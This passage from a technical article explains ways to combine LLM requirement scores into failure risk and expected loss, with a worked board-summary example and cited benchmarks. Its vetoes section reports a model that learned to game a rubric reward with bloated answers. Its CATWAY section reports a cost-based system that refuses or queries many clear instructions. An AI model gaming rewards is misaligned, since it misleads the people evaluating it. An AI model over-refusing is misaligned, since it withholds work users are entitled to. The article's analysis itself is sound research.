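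An ambiguity matters only if it changes the verdict. A draft with 90 words in the summary and 25 in the actions meets the limit under both readings, so its specification uncertainty for that requirement is zero. Revising a draft until it satisfies every plausible reading is often easier than asking the user.

The judge and the programs can check an existing draft against several readings of each requirement without new drafts being generated. Five readings for each of four requirements take twenty checks. The weights are a weaker point because they come from a model's guesses about what people mean, and these experiments don't test whether those guesses match what users say when asked.

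Missing requirements don't appear in the table, but clarifying the whole request as well as the individual requirements can reveal some of them. For example, a model might propose that "actions" means either steps the company has already taken or steps the board should approve. If no listed requirement covers the difference, the list probably lacks an item. A person can then add it, or ask the user, before anyone relies on the scores.

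## Combining requirement scores into one risk

Suppose the user has settled what the word limit and the ban on names cover, and we sample 100 drafts of the board summary to decide whether this model should write it. Of these drafts, 85 meet the goal, 90 stay within the word limit, 95 name nobody and 98 have the right output format. Ignoring sampling error, the satisfaction probabilities for the next draft are 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. Several simple rules combine these probabilities into one number, and their results differ widely.

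| Rule | What it calculates | Score | One minus the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | chance of meeting all four, if they are independent | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | chance of meeting the least reliable one | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic mean | average share of the requirements met | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean | fourth root of the product | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Overall risk here means the probability that a draft fails at least one requirement. Only the product is meant to estimate this, and it assumes that meeting one requirement doesn't change the probability of meeting the others.

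### What the minimum and the means measure

The minimum equals the chance of meeting every requirement only if every draft that breaks some requirement also misses the goal. Otherwise the true risk is above 0.15. The minimum also depends only on the lowest score, so ten requirements at 0.85 get the same result as one at 0.85 and nine that never fail. It also tends to be an estimate that is low by chance. If four requirements all have a true pass rate of 0.90 and we estimate each from its own 20 drafts, the lowest of the four estimates averages about 0.83.

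The arithmetic mean of the scores is the share of requirements that we expect a draft to meet, whether or not the failures are independent. But it lets good scores make up for bad ones. Suppose a finished draft is in valid JSON but fails the length requirement with 131 words, and a judge gives it 0.85 for the goal and 0.95 for the ban on names. Its mean score is (0.85 + 0 + 0.95 + 1) / 4, or 0.70, which suggests a risk of 0.30 even though the draft has certainly failed the request.

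The mean can also rank drafts in the wrong order. A draft with scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 has a higher mean than one with four scores of 0.85 (0.87 against 0.85), but a lower product (0.49 against 0.52) because it has a 50% chance of failing the last requirement.

The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. It ranks drafts of the same request exactly as the product does, but across requests it removes the effect of the number of requirements. Four requirements at 0.95 and twelve at 0.95 both have a geometric mean of 0.95, although if the requirements are independent, a draft meets all four 81% of the time and all twelve only 54% of the time. The geometric mean doesn't reflect this difference in risk, so it is a poor guide to which of the two outputs to check.

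### Meeting every requirement and meeting most of them

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OCTOBENCH*, report both an all-or-nothing measure and an average. Their benchmark gives coding agents 217 tasks, with an average of about 33 yes/no checks per task. The checks cover instructions from the user, the system prompt, the project's files and other sources, and three judge models mark them. For each task, only the checks that apply count:

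instance success rate (ISR) = share of tasks in which every check passes

check item success rate (CSR) = share of checks passed in each task, averaged over the tasks

The ISR corresponds to the chance of meeting every requirement, and the CSR to the arithmetic mean. The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.5, had a CSR of 85.64% and an ISR of 28.11%. Someone who read its CSR as the chance of meeting every requirement would expect about six successes in seven runs, but would get about two. The other seven models had CSRs between 79% and 84% and ISRs between 9% and 19%.

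The two measures can move in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.5 passed a larger share of checks in the coding tool Kilo than in Claude Code (89.26% against 84.39%) but completed fewer tasks without a fault (20.00% against 28.39%). Feedback on failed checks raised the CSR of ChatGLM-4.6 by 2.69 points and its ISR by 16.79, since correcting a task's last failure makes the whole task count as a success.

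We can use these figures to test the product. If 33 checks each passed independently with a probability of 0.8564, a run would pass them all only 0.6% of the time. The actual figure is 28%, so failures must be concentrated in some runs. Some tasks may be harder than others, or one failure within a task may make others more likely. We can't tell from the two success rates which explanation is right, but it matters for a single request. If tasks differ only in difficulty, the product can still be right for each task when we use that task's own pass rates.

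### Bounds that need no assumption

Even without knowing how failures are related, we can limit the overall risk. In the 100 drafts, 15 miss the goal, 10 are too long, 5 name someone and 2 have the wrong format. If these failures overlap as much as possible, the 15 drafts that miss the goal include all the other failures, and 15% of drafts fail. If no draft fails twice, 15 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 32% of them fail. In general,

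largest component risk ≤ overall risk ≤ sum of the component risks

with the upper limit capped at 1. For the board summary, the overall risk lies between 0.15 and 0.32.

The product's estimate of 0.29 is close to the top of this range. When the component risks are small, independent failures rarely coincide, so the combined risk is nearly the sum of their individual risks. If the failures are not independent, the true risk can be at most about 3 percentage points higher than 0.29, but up to 14 points lower.

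The range may be enough to make a decision. Whatever the dependence, a company that tolerates a risk of 0.10 should not use this model without checking its drafts, and a company that tolerates 0.35 can use it. The dependence affects the decision only if the company's limit is between 0.15 and 0.32.

The range usually narrows once a draft exists, because programs settle the hard requirements. Suppose a draft passes both program checks, and a judge scores it 0.85 on the goal and 0.95 on the ban on names. Its risk is then between 0.15 and 0.20. The bounds are much less useful for long lists. For 33 checks with a risk of 0.14 each, they run from 0.14 to 1.

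### Correlation between two requirements

To get a single value within the range, we need to know how often failures coincide. For two requirements with satisfaction probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between the two outcomes, counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. It is positive if failures tend to occur together and negative if they tend to occur in different drafts.

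Long drafts are likely to break the word limit and the ban on names together. With r = 0, a draft meets both requirements with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. With r = 0.3, the formula adds 0.3 × 0.065, which gives 0.875, so the risk of failing at least one falls from 0.145 to 0.125.

For these two requirements, r must lie between −0.08 and 0.69, because at least 85% of drafts must meet both and at most 90% can. When a model meets both requirements most of the time, a strong negative correlation is impossible because failures are too rare to produce one, even if they all fall in different drafts. This is another reason the product is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

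With three or more requirements, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the probability that a draft meets them all. Suppose a draft meets requirement A if one fair coin lands heads, B if a second does, and C if the two coins match. Each requirement has probability 1/2, and every pair is uncorrelated. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/8, but the draft meets all three with probability 1/4, because the coins match whenever both land heads. If C instead required the coins to differ, every pair would still be uncorrelated, but no draft could meet all three.

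### Calibrated scores with a wrong product

Multiplying well-calibrated component scores does not always give a calibrated total. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which one fair coin determines whether both steps of an agent's task succeed. The agent reports a confidence of 1/2 at each step, which is perfectly calibrated because each step succeeds half the time. The product of these confidences is 1/4, but the probability that both steps succeed is 1/2.

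Suppose an agent's two steps depend on the same fair coin flip, so each has a confidence of 1/2. If both steps succeed on heads, the agent completes the task half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the agent never completes it. Multiplying the confidences gives 1/4 in both cases, and the confidences alone don't show which case applies.

The argument uses only two yes/no outcomes and their probabilities, and doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so it also applies to requirements. It fits requirements slightly better than agents. For agents, it relies on the assumption that one failed step ruins the whole task, which isn't true of an agent that can retry, whereas an output that breaks one requirement has by definition not met them all. The case with a true probability of zero corresponds to the conflict between banning names and stating who is responsible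 for each action.

The counterexample shows only how wrong the product can be. Lin and colleagues also measured its error on real models. In one experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The confidences for single answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.20. Multiplying them to get a confidence for the whole chain gave an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53.

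Most of that error came from overconfidence. In the one condition where mistakes were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the single answers accounted for 0.468 of the overestimate and dependence for 0.048. The questions were unrelated by design, which limits how much dependence this setup could show. Still, it shows how multiplying scores makes their errors grow. If each of our four satisfaction probabilities were 0.05 too high, the true product would be 0.57 instead of 0.71, a difference of 0.14.

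Dependence mattered more in the ALFWorld household tasks, where each action affects what the agent can do next. For a small Qwen model, the product of the success rates at each step gave a 49.0% chance of reaching step 20 without an error, but the true figure was 62.2%. The mistakes clustered in the same runs, so the product overstated the risk, as the formula predicts for positive correlations.

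### The chain rule

Multiplication is always correct if we multiply the right probabilities. The chain rule uses, for each requirement, the chance of meeting it given that the draft has met all the earlier ones:

P(all met) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

This needs no assumption about independence. Here is how it might look for the 100 drafts:

| Requirement | Among all drafts | Among drafts that met the earlier ones |
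|---|---|---|
| Goal | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Word limit | 90 of 100 | 79 of 85 |
| Ban on names | 95 of 100 | 77 of 79 |
| Output format | 98 of 100 | 76 of 77 |

The fractions in the last column multiply to 76/100, so the overall risk is 0.24. Multiplying the fractions in the middle column instead would put the risk at 0.29, which is too high because drafts that ramble tend to both miss the point and exceed the word limit.

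Lin and colleagues give a formula for the difference between the columns. Let pₖ be the chance of meeting requirement k among all drafts and qₖ the chance among drafts that met the earlier ones. R is the chance of meeting all the earlier ones, and rₖ is the correlation between doing that and meeting requirement k. Then

qₖ = pₖ + rₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − R) / R)

For the word limit, R is 0.85 and a correlation of 0.23 raises the pass rate from 0.90 to 0.93. The last factor grows as R falls, from 0.42 when R is 0.85 to 2 when R is 0.2. A weak correlation that has little effect with four requirements can therefore have a large effect with thirty, because R can be much lower.

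Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives the share of drafts that met every requirement. Anyone who has checked the same drafts against every requirement can count those drafts directly and doesn't need a rule for combining scores. With 76 of 100 drafts meeting every requirement, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of meeting them all runs from 0.66 to 0.84. Multiplying the four separate pass rates would give an estimate that is barely more precise and might be biased.

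The chain rule is more useful when some checks take more resources than others. We can run the parser and the word counter on every draft, then run the judge only on the drafts that pass. The judge's pass rate is then conditional on the hard requirements, so we can correctly multiply it by the share of drafts that reached the judge. The result may be wrong if we use pass rates from a different set of drafts instead. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which applies the chain rule to the stages of a reasoning process, warns that the conditional probabilities need not equal each stage's success rate on its own.

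With a single finished draft, we have nothing to count, because a judge gives only one probability per requirement. We could ask the judge how likely the draft is to meet the second requirement if it meets the first, but none of these studies tests whether models answer such questions sensibly. The bounds are safer here, and they are often narrow enough after the program checks.

### Testing the product on instructions

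*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested the product on lists of instructions that a program can check. One benchmark adds up to ten instructions to a writing task, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas. The other adds up to six style rules to a Python programming task. The researchers chose instructions that don't conflict.

They used three methods to predict the share of responses that meet every instruction. The first multiplied the instructions' pass rates when the model received each one alone. The second multiplied their pass rates when the model received them together. The third was a logistic regression that used only the number of instructions. The table gives each method's average absolute error over six models.

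| Task | Product, rates measured alone | Product, rates measured together | Number of instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, 5 instructions | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Writing, 10 instructions | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Code, 3 instructions | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Code, 6 instructions | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the rates measured on the full request gave accurate estimates, even though the product ignores dependence between requirements. The errors for ten instructions probably overstate this accuracy, since few responses met all ten and any low estimate would be close. The large errors came from using rates measured with fewer instructions than the full request contained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code short enough 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others.

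So the pass rates we multiply must be measured on the complete request. A company that has measured how often a model produces valid JSON on other tasks can't simply reuse that figure for the board summary.

Counting the instructions worked nearly as well as the product and required far less information. A regression fitted to lists of up to nine instructions predicted the result for ten with an error of 0.03. But it gives every list of the same length the same risk, so it can't distinguish the riskier of two requests with four requirements each, or identify which draft to check.

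The tests used models from 2024, but *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) finds a similar pattern in newer ones. Vasileva gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, between one and twelve constraints at a time and checked the responses with programs. On average, the models met a lone constraint about 72% of the time, and each added constraint reduced this per-constraint rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

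Vasileva also measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraints. The average was only 0.067, and more than half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. Constraints that did fail together mostly did so because they depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that refers to the sentence count.

Even when constraints are nearly independent within each model, we can't multiply averages taken over all the models. Eight factors of 0.41 multiply to less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%. The product is too low because it ignores the differences between strong models, which meet all eight constraints fairly often, and weak ones, which almost never do.

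Models may also differ in how much their failures cluster. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of individual constraints and met every constraint in 39.4% of prompts. Llama 3.1 405B met slightly more individual constraints (46.4%) but met every constraint in only 12.4% of prompts. Vasileva attributes such differences to how correlated each model's failures are. Part of the contrast may come from the averaging, because prompts with many constraints seem to count for more in the per-constraint rate than in the per-prompt rate. Her correlations are medians over the models, so they would not reveal a few models whose failures cluster strongly.

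*SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark of coding instructions, also explains its results by multiplication. With three or more instructions, most advanced models met all of them in fewer than half of the tasks. If passing each instruction is independent of passing the others, a success rate below 50% on three instructions implies an average pass rate below about 79% per instruction. A rate that low fits the pattern of pass rates dropping as the list grows, but the models may have been that unreliable even on single instructions.

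### Pairs of constraints that help or hinder each other

A few pairs of requirements can interact strongly even when the average correlation is low. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tests all 231 pairs from a set of instructions. Fifteen pairs are logically impossible to satisfy together, such as valid JSON with markdown headers. About 12% of the rest fail far more often than expected from their individual pass rates, so multiplying those rates would understate the risk for these pairs. The 12% figure needs some caution because the confidence interval printed beside it, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't contain it.

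*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such interactions in business writing. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts, each with 1 to 20 constraints, for texts such as marketing emails and internal memos. The paper defines pairwise constraint compliance as the share of responses that follow both constraints in a pair. It reports the correlations stronger than 0.2 in either direction.

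In five of the seven models, responses that used the required keywords were less likely to reach the readability target, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.34. This makes sense because the keywords included long words such as "mindfulness" and "convenience", which lower the readability score. Other relationships varied by model. For example, the instructions to start with a special marker and to answer in JSON had a correlation of −0.531 for Qwen3 8B but +0.625 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

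However, we can't use these correlations in the formula for two requirements. The strongest one for Qwen3, +0.783, is between keeping paragraphs short and keeping the whole text short. Qwen3 followed the first instruction 62% of the time and the second 99% of the time. Two yes/no outcomes with those rates can't have a correlation above about 0.1, because in nearly all the cases where Qwen3 failed the first instruction, it must have followed the second. The correlations probably come from graded scores between 0 and 1, or the rates were very different in prompts that contained both constraints.

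A strong correlation can also make no practical difference when both requirements rarely fail. Qwen3 and Claude each followed the marker and JSON instructions more than 99% of the time, so each model's chance of following both is above 98%, whatever the correlation. The correlation is worth investigating for pairs in which both requirements fail fairly often, which in the board summary are the goal and the word limit.

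### Duplicated requirements

Listing the same requirement twice is an extreme case of dependence. Suppose the list includes both "at most 120 words" and "no longer than 120 words". A draft that meets one always meets the other, so the true risk doesn't change. But the product includes the factor 0.90 twice, so the computed risk rises from 0.29 to 0.36. If the goal is listed twice instead, the computed risk rises to 0.39. In general, m copies of a requirement with satisfaction probability p contribute pᵐ to the product when they should contribute p.

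The other rules react differently:

- The minimum doesn't change.
- The chain rule doesn't change either, because the chance of meeting the copy given that the draft met the original is 1.
- The arithmetic mean moves slightly towards the duplicated score, so the apparent risk goes from 0.080 to 0.084 when the word limit appears twice.
- The upper bound rises from 0.32 to 0.42. It is still a valid bound, but a less useful one.

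Near-duplicates such as "short" and "concise" have almost the same effect as exact duplicates. They are harder to spot in the list but easier to find in the sampled drafts. If nearly every draft that fails one requirement also fails the other, we should merge them or count them together. This check needs enough failed drafts to compare, so it works for a requirement that fails in a tenth of drafts but not for one that fails in a hundredth.

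Splitting a requirement into parts can cause the same problem. If we score the output format as three requirements with a probability of 0.98 each, the risk computed from the product rises from 0.29 to 0.32, even though the receiving program still rejects the same drafts. The product therefore partly measures how detailed the list of requirements is, much as the product of Matsnev's agent confidences mostly measured the number of steps.

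### Choosing a rule

Before a draft exists, the best estimate of the overall risk is the share of sampled drafts that fail at least one requirement. This automatically accounts for dependence between requirements and for duplicates. But the estimate depends on the checks, and their errors add up over a list of requirements. When Harada and colleagues tested responses to five instructions, GPT-4o judged that 81.5% met all five, but programs accepted only 57.4%.

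Multiplying the requirements' pass rates is defensible if the requirements are distinct and compatible and the rates come from the same model answering the complete request. The product is then likely to be slightly pessimistic, which is often acceptable when the aim is to catch failures. For a finished draft, multiplying is a reasonable way to combine the judge's probabilities for the soft requirements, as long as we report the bounds with the product.

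The minimum score is a sensible way to choose what a reviewer checks first. For the board summary, it points to the goal, which the reviewer can act on without knowing how the other failures are related. The minimum shouldn't be used as the overall risk unless one requirement is much less reliable than all the others together.

The arithmetic mean suits cases where partial success has value. An editor who will correct every draft may want to know how many faults to expect, and the component risks add up to 0.32 faults per draft. Like all the rules above, this treats a few extra words as seriously as a fault involving an employee's name. The geometric mean is harder to justify. Within one request, it gives the same ranking as the product, and between requests, it hides the extra risk of a longer list of requirements. It can help compare how reliably a model handles individual requirements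 in requests of different lengths, but it isn't a probability of failure.

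## Weighting requirements by importance

To count naming the shift manager as worse than a few extra words, we need to know how bad each failure is as well as how likely it is. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) gives the field's usual definition, in which risk depends on both the likelihood of an outcome and the severity of its consequences.

Take the 100 drafts again, and let an overlong summary cost 1. On that scale, suppose that broken JSON costs 5 because someone has to rerun the model, a summary that misses the point costs 20, and naming a person costs 100. The expected loss is the sum of each component risk multiplied by its cost:

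expected loss = Σ cⱼrⱼ, summed over the requirements j

| Requirement | Component risk r | Cost c | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.15 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Word limit | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ban on names | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Output format | 0.02 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 8.2 |

An unchecked draft costs the company, on average, about as much as eight overlong summaries. Naming someone accounts for the largest share of that cost, even though drafts miss the goal three times as often as they name someone. Halving the risk of naming someone would save the equivalent of 2.5 overlong summaries per draft, while getting the length right every time would save 0.1.

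Kutej and Rass treat uncertainty as separate from likelihood and severity. It is how confident we can be in the estimates of each. Five drafts in 100 named someone, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 11.3%. The loss from naming people could therefore be from 1.6 to 11.3, and the loss from missing the goal from 1.7 to 4.7, so we can't be sure which is larger. The review also distinguishes ignorance, where nobody knows the relevant outcomes well enough to give them probabilities. A requirement missing from the list is an example, and the total of 8.2 doesn't include any loss from it.

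### What a weighted mean measures

Many systems report a weighted mean, which is the weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights. With the costs as weights, the mean for the board summary is 8.2/126, or 0.065. This understates the probability that a draft fails, since 24 of the 100 drafts broke at least one requirement. No other weights would give 0.24, because a weighted mean can't exceed the largest component risk, which is 0.15 here. The probability of at least one failure is always at least as high as that largest risk.

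Multiplying the mean by the sum of the weights gives an expected loss only if the weights are costs. In that case, the mean ranks drafts of one request in the same order as the expected loss, but it doesn't show how much is at stake. If the summary were for an internal file and every cost were a hundred times smaller, the mean would still be 0.065.

A weighted mean of uncertainties is even harder to interpret because uncertainty, like the spread between samples, is low when failure is certain. Importance weights should multiply each requirement's risk of failure, not its entropy.

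### When costs don't add up

The expected loss doesn't depend on whether failures are independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Correlation between failures can move the probability of at least one failure between 0.15 and 0.32, but the expected loss stays at 8.2. Correlation only changes how the loss is spread across drafts, for example many drafts with one fault each or a few drafts with several.

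The sum does assume that two failures together cost as much as the two separately. Suppose there is no time to rerun the model, so broken JSON leaves the board without a summary. That costs 20 whatever the text contains. Missing the goal adds nothing, and a name in the text harms nobody because nobody reads it. The other costs then count only when the JSON works:

expected loss = 20 × P(format fails) + Σ cⱼ × P(requirement j fails and format works), summed over the other requirements

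If format failures are unrelated to the other failures, this gives 0.4 + 0.98 × 8.1, or 8.3, compared with 8.5 from adding 0.4 and 8.1. The difference is small because the model rarely breaks the JSON. For a model that breaks it in 30% of drafts, the correct figure would be 11.7 and the simple sum 14.1.

Failures can also make each other worse. A summary that names the shift manager and wrongly blames her for the incident might carry a loss of 300 instead of 120. If two of the 100 drafts do this, the expected loss rises by 0.02 × 180, or 3.6. When losses interact like this, we need to know how often failures coincide to calculate the expected loss, just as we do to calculate the probability of failure.

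Duplicate requirements have to share one weight. Otherwise, listing the ban on names twice adds another 5 to the total.

### Where the weights come from

| Source | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's stated priorities | a user who will compare failures | people may know the order but not the amounts |
| Expert judgement | someone who knows what the failures lead to | experts disagree, and nobody records their reasons |
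| A model's guess | the request and the list | the model doesn't know this company or its legal duties |
| Equal weights | nothing | minor requirements outvote the goal |
| A fit to past failures | records of failures and what they cost | the worst failures are too rare to fit |

We can get amounts from a user by asking about trade-offs, such as "How many overlong summaries would you accept to avoid one that names somebody?" An answer of 100 gives the ratio in the example. Fitting has trouble with rare failures, and if the records show only which outputs users rejected, the fitted weights predict rejection rather than harm.

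Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, compared equal weights with several ways of having a model choose them. They used six benchmarks that mark the better of two responses. A judge model checked each response against a list of criteria, and the response with the higher weighted score counted as the winner. All the methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts. Averaged over the six benchmarks, they picked the better response this often:

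| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| Numbers that GPT-4.1 assigned to the whole list | 73.2% |
| Coarse levels of importance from GPT-4.1 | 74.5% |
| Lower weights for overlapping criteria | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1's comparisons of two criteria at a time | 75.7% |

Asking a model to give every criterion a numerical weight was hardly better than weighting them equally, and on two benchmarks it was worse. Reducing the weight of overlapping criteria helped more, although that method doesn't measure importance. Part of the benefit of weighting therefore comes from removing duplication.

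The last method has the model compare every pair of criteria in both orders, and counts one as more important only if both answers agree. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, such as three times as much. The comparisons go into a matrix, and its principal eigenvector gives a set of weights whose ratios roughly match all the comparisons. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model repeats them. The researchers chose the multiple and the tolerance for contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may overstate how well the method works, though it also did well with other multiples.

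These weights reflect the order of importance, but not how many times worse it is to violate one requirement than another. Suppose the model puts our requirements in the right order: names, goal, format, length. With a multiple of three, the weights are 0.48, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.09, so naming a person counts about five times as much as exceeding the word limit, rather than a hundred times. When we multiply the weights by the component risks, the goal contributes 0.041 and the ban on names 0.024, so the method points to the wrong requirement even though the order is right. Pairwise comparison can help choose between two responses, but we can't calculate an expected loss without the actual ratios. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare.

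*Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) applies expert-style weights to medical advice. Its scoring method searches the advice for risky phrases, such as instructions to change a dose, and gives each phrase a weight set by hand. Discouraging someone from seeking care, for example, has a higher weight than a general cue of urgency. Doshi says the weights express relative severity, not calibrated harm. The method doesn't check whether the advice is correct, so even sound advice to go to the emergency room raises the score. In our terms, the score measures the severity of a failure but not its probability.

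The score is also divided by 1 + log(1 + length), so with natural logarithms, the same dangerous sentence scores about a third lower in a 500-token answer than in a 50-token one, though the patient may follow it in either. Doshi tested the score on 200 synthetic prompts, mostly with small, old models. The score distinguished between the models, but the test doesn't show that the weights match real harm.

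Some papers give no reason for their weights. In *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, Ruffenach (2026) combines three uncertainty signals with weights of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and adds 0.10 when the model's confidence is below 0.20. The result determines whether the system answers, computes more, looks for more context or abstains. The paper doesn't explain why the first two signals count twice as much as the third, or test other weights. Kutej and Rass criticise a similar habit in risk management, where people often choose a method without justifying it.

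The costs in Ruffenach's system matter even more than the weights. The system's measure of success is accuracy minus 0.02 times the average cost of the actions, where answering costs 1 and abstaining 0.5. A correct answer is worth 0.98, a wrong one −0.02 and an abstention −0.01. Wrong answers are thus barely worse than no answer, which would be a strange preference for medical advice or a board summary. The paper reports a result of 0.105, from an accuracy of 0.16 and an average cost of 2.76, but the result would be negative if the multiplier were 0.06.

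### Vetoes

In an average, good scores can make up for a critical failure. Suppose one draft has satisfaction probabilities of 0.98 for the goal and 0.60 for the ban on names, and passes both program checks. A second draft has 0.95 for the goal and 0.99 for the ban on names, but is five words too long. With equal weights, the first draft has the higher mean, 0.90 against 0.74, but its expected loss is 40.4, compared with 3 for the second.

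*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much damage this can do when a model learns from such a score. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to give medical advice, rewarding it with a weighted sum over a list of criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria it trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and the training hadn't used. The model had learned to earn points from criteria that were easy to meet. It answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

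Changing the weights didn't help (25.3). *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) suggests why by treating weighting and aggregation as separate choices. New weights change how much each criterion counts, but meeting one criterion can still make up for failing another. When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that each group counted only if all its criteria were met, the physicians' score rose to 34.9. It rose to 36.8 when they rewrote the groups and added failure clauses, each of which cancels a group if a named fault occurs.

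The evidence for strict vetoes is weaker than it appears from these figures. Giving partial credit within the rewritten groups (36.3) and having the judge give one score for the whole list (36.7) worked about as well. With each of these rewards, the trained model stayed well below the untrained one. A language model also applied the physicians' criteria. The model drafting the board summary hasn't been trained against our score, so offsetting should be less of a problem there, but it could return if we generate many drafts and keep the highest-scoring one.

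The simplest veto sets the score to zero if any critical requirement is unmet, as *CARE* (2026) does to stop models from exploiting their reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a softer rule for graded scores. It sets the total to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied.

Neither rule works unchanged on probabilities. A judge almost never gives a probability of exactly 1, so the softer rule would reject a draft with probabilities of 0.99 for two essential requirements. A threshold of 0.5 would let through a draft with a 49% chance of naming someone. A veto for the board summary needs a limit that fits the stakes, such as a maximum 2% risk of naming anyone. A limit that low only makes sense if the judge's probabilities are calibrated.

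A veto's effect may also depend on where it is applied. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) includes a reward with seven fixed weights and a threshold of 0.5 on logic and factuality. The threshold still fed into a single number and had no measurable effect. The paper instead applies the constraint at the final decision.

If the losses assigned to each failure are right, the expected loss weights a critical failure correctly, but it still lets a lower risk of other failures offset a higher risk of the critical one. It ranks a draft with a 4% risk of naming someone and no other risk (a loss of 4) above one with a 1% risk of naming someone and a 20% risk of missing the goal (a loss of 5). That ranking is correct if the company accepts the trade-off. If the law forbids naming employees, that requirement needs a veto.

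### Turning costs into a decision

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, uses expected loss to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. A language model first estimates how likely the instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The system then looks up what each action would cost in each case:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
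| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is clear with probability 0.9 and unsafe with probability 0.1. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for executing it, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing. The robot should therefore ask, even though the instruction is probably clear.

The thresholds follow from the costs, so nobody has to set them by hand. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear and the only alternative is that it is unsafe, executing is cheaper than asking when

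20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p), so p > 18/19 ≈ 0.95

The same calculation for asking and refusing shows that the robot should refuse when p is below 0.4. If the only alternative is that the instruction is ambiguous, refusing is never best because asking has a lower loss either way.

Derner tested CATWAY with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On household instructions, its average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 for a prompt that told the model the costs and asked for the lowest-cost action, and 0.83 for a prompt that only asked what to do. In the tests that included unsafe instructions, CATWAY carried out none of the 142. But it carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the prompt that only asked what to do.

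CATWAY had some advantages in the comparison, since it learned from 432 labelled instructions and made eleven model calls per decision, while the prompts used no labelled data and one call. In new settings, it was significantly better than the prompt that stated the costs for only two of the six model configurations. Stating the costs in the prompt is therefore a reasonable low-compute alternative for some models.

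Derner also tried a veto that blocked execution when the estimated chance of danger was too high. The veto changed the average loss by at most 0.004, probably because a penalty of 20 already made the system very cautious.

CATWAY is applied to instructions before any action is taken, so using its calculation for finished outputs is an inference. For the board summary, the choices might be to send the draft, have a person check and correct it at a cost of 6, or have a person write the summary from scratch at a cost of 15. The company should send the draft if the expected loss from sending it is below 6, and have it checked otherwise. At these costs, writing from scratch is never the best option, though it could be if bad drafts took much longer to correct.

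### Testing whether the decision survives other weights

The costs are rough, so it is worth finding out how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. A typical draft has an expected loss of 8.2, which is more than the 6 for a check. We can change one cost at a time and find the point at which sending drafts unchecked becomes cheaper:

| Requirement | Assumed cost | Sending is cheaper if the cost is |
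|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | below 5.3 |
| Word limit | 1 | never |
| Ban on names | 100 | below 56 |
| Output format | 5 | never |

Nobody needs to settle the exact penalty for an overlong summary or broken JSON, because the loss stays above 6 even if one of those penalties is zero. The penalty for naming someone could be off by 40% without changing the decision.

Changing one cost at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. If all four true costs are lower than assumed by the same factor, the decision changes once they are below 73% of the assumed values. Such a shared error matters when comparing the loss with the cost of a check, but not when ranking drafts, because the ranking depends only on the ratios between costs.

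Changing the weights can alter some conclusions from a dataset but not others. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) recalculates the scores of Korean essays with different weights. All four language models still scored higher on average than the students, but two of the models swapped ranks.

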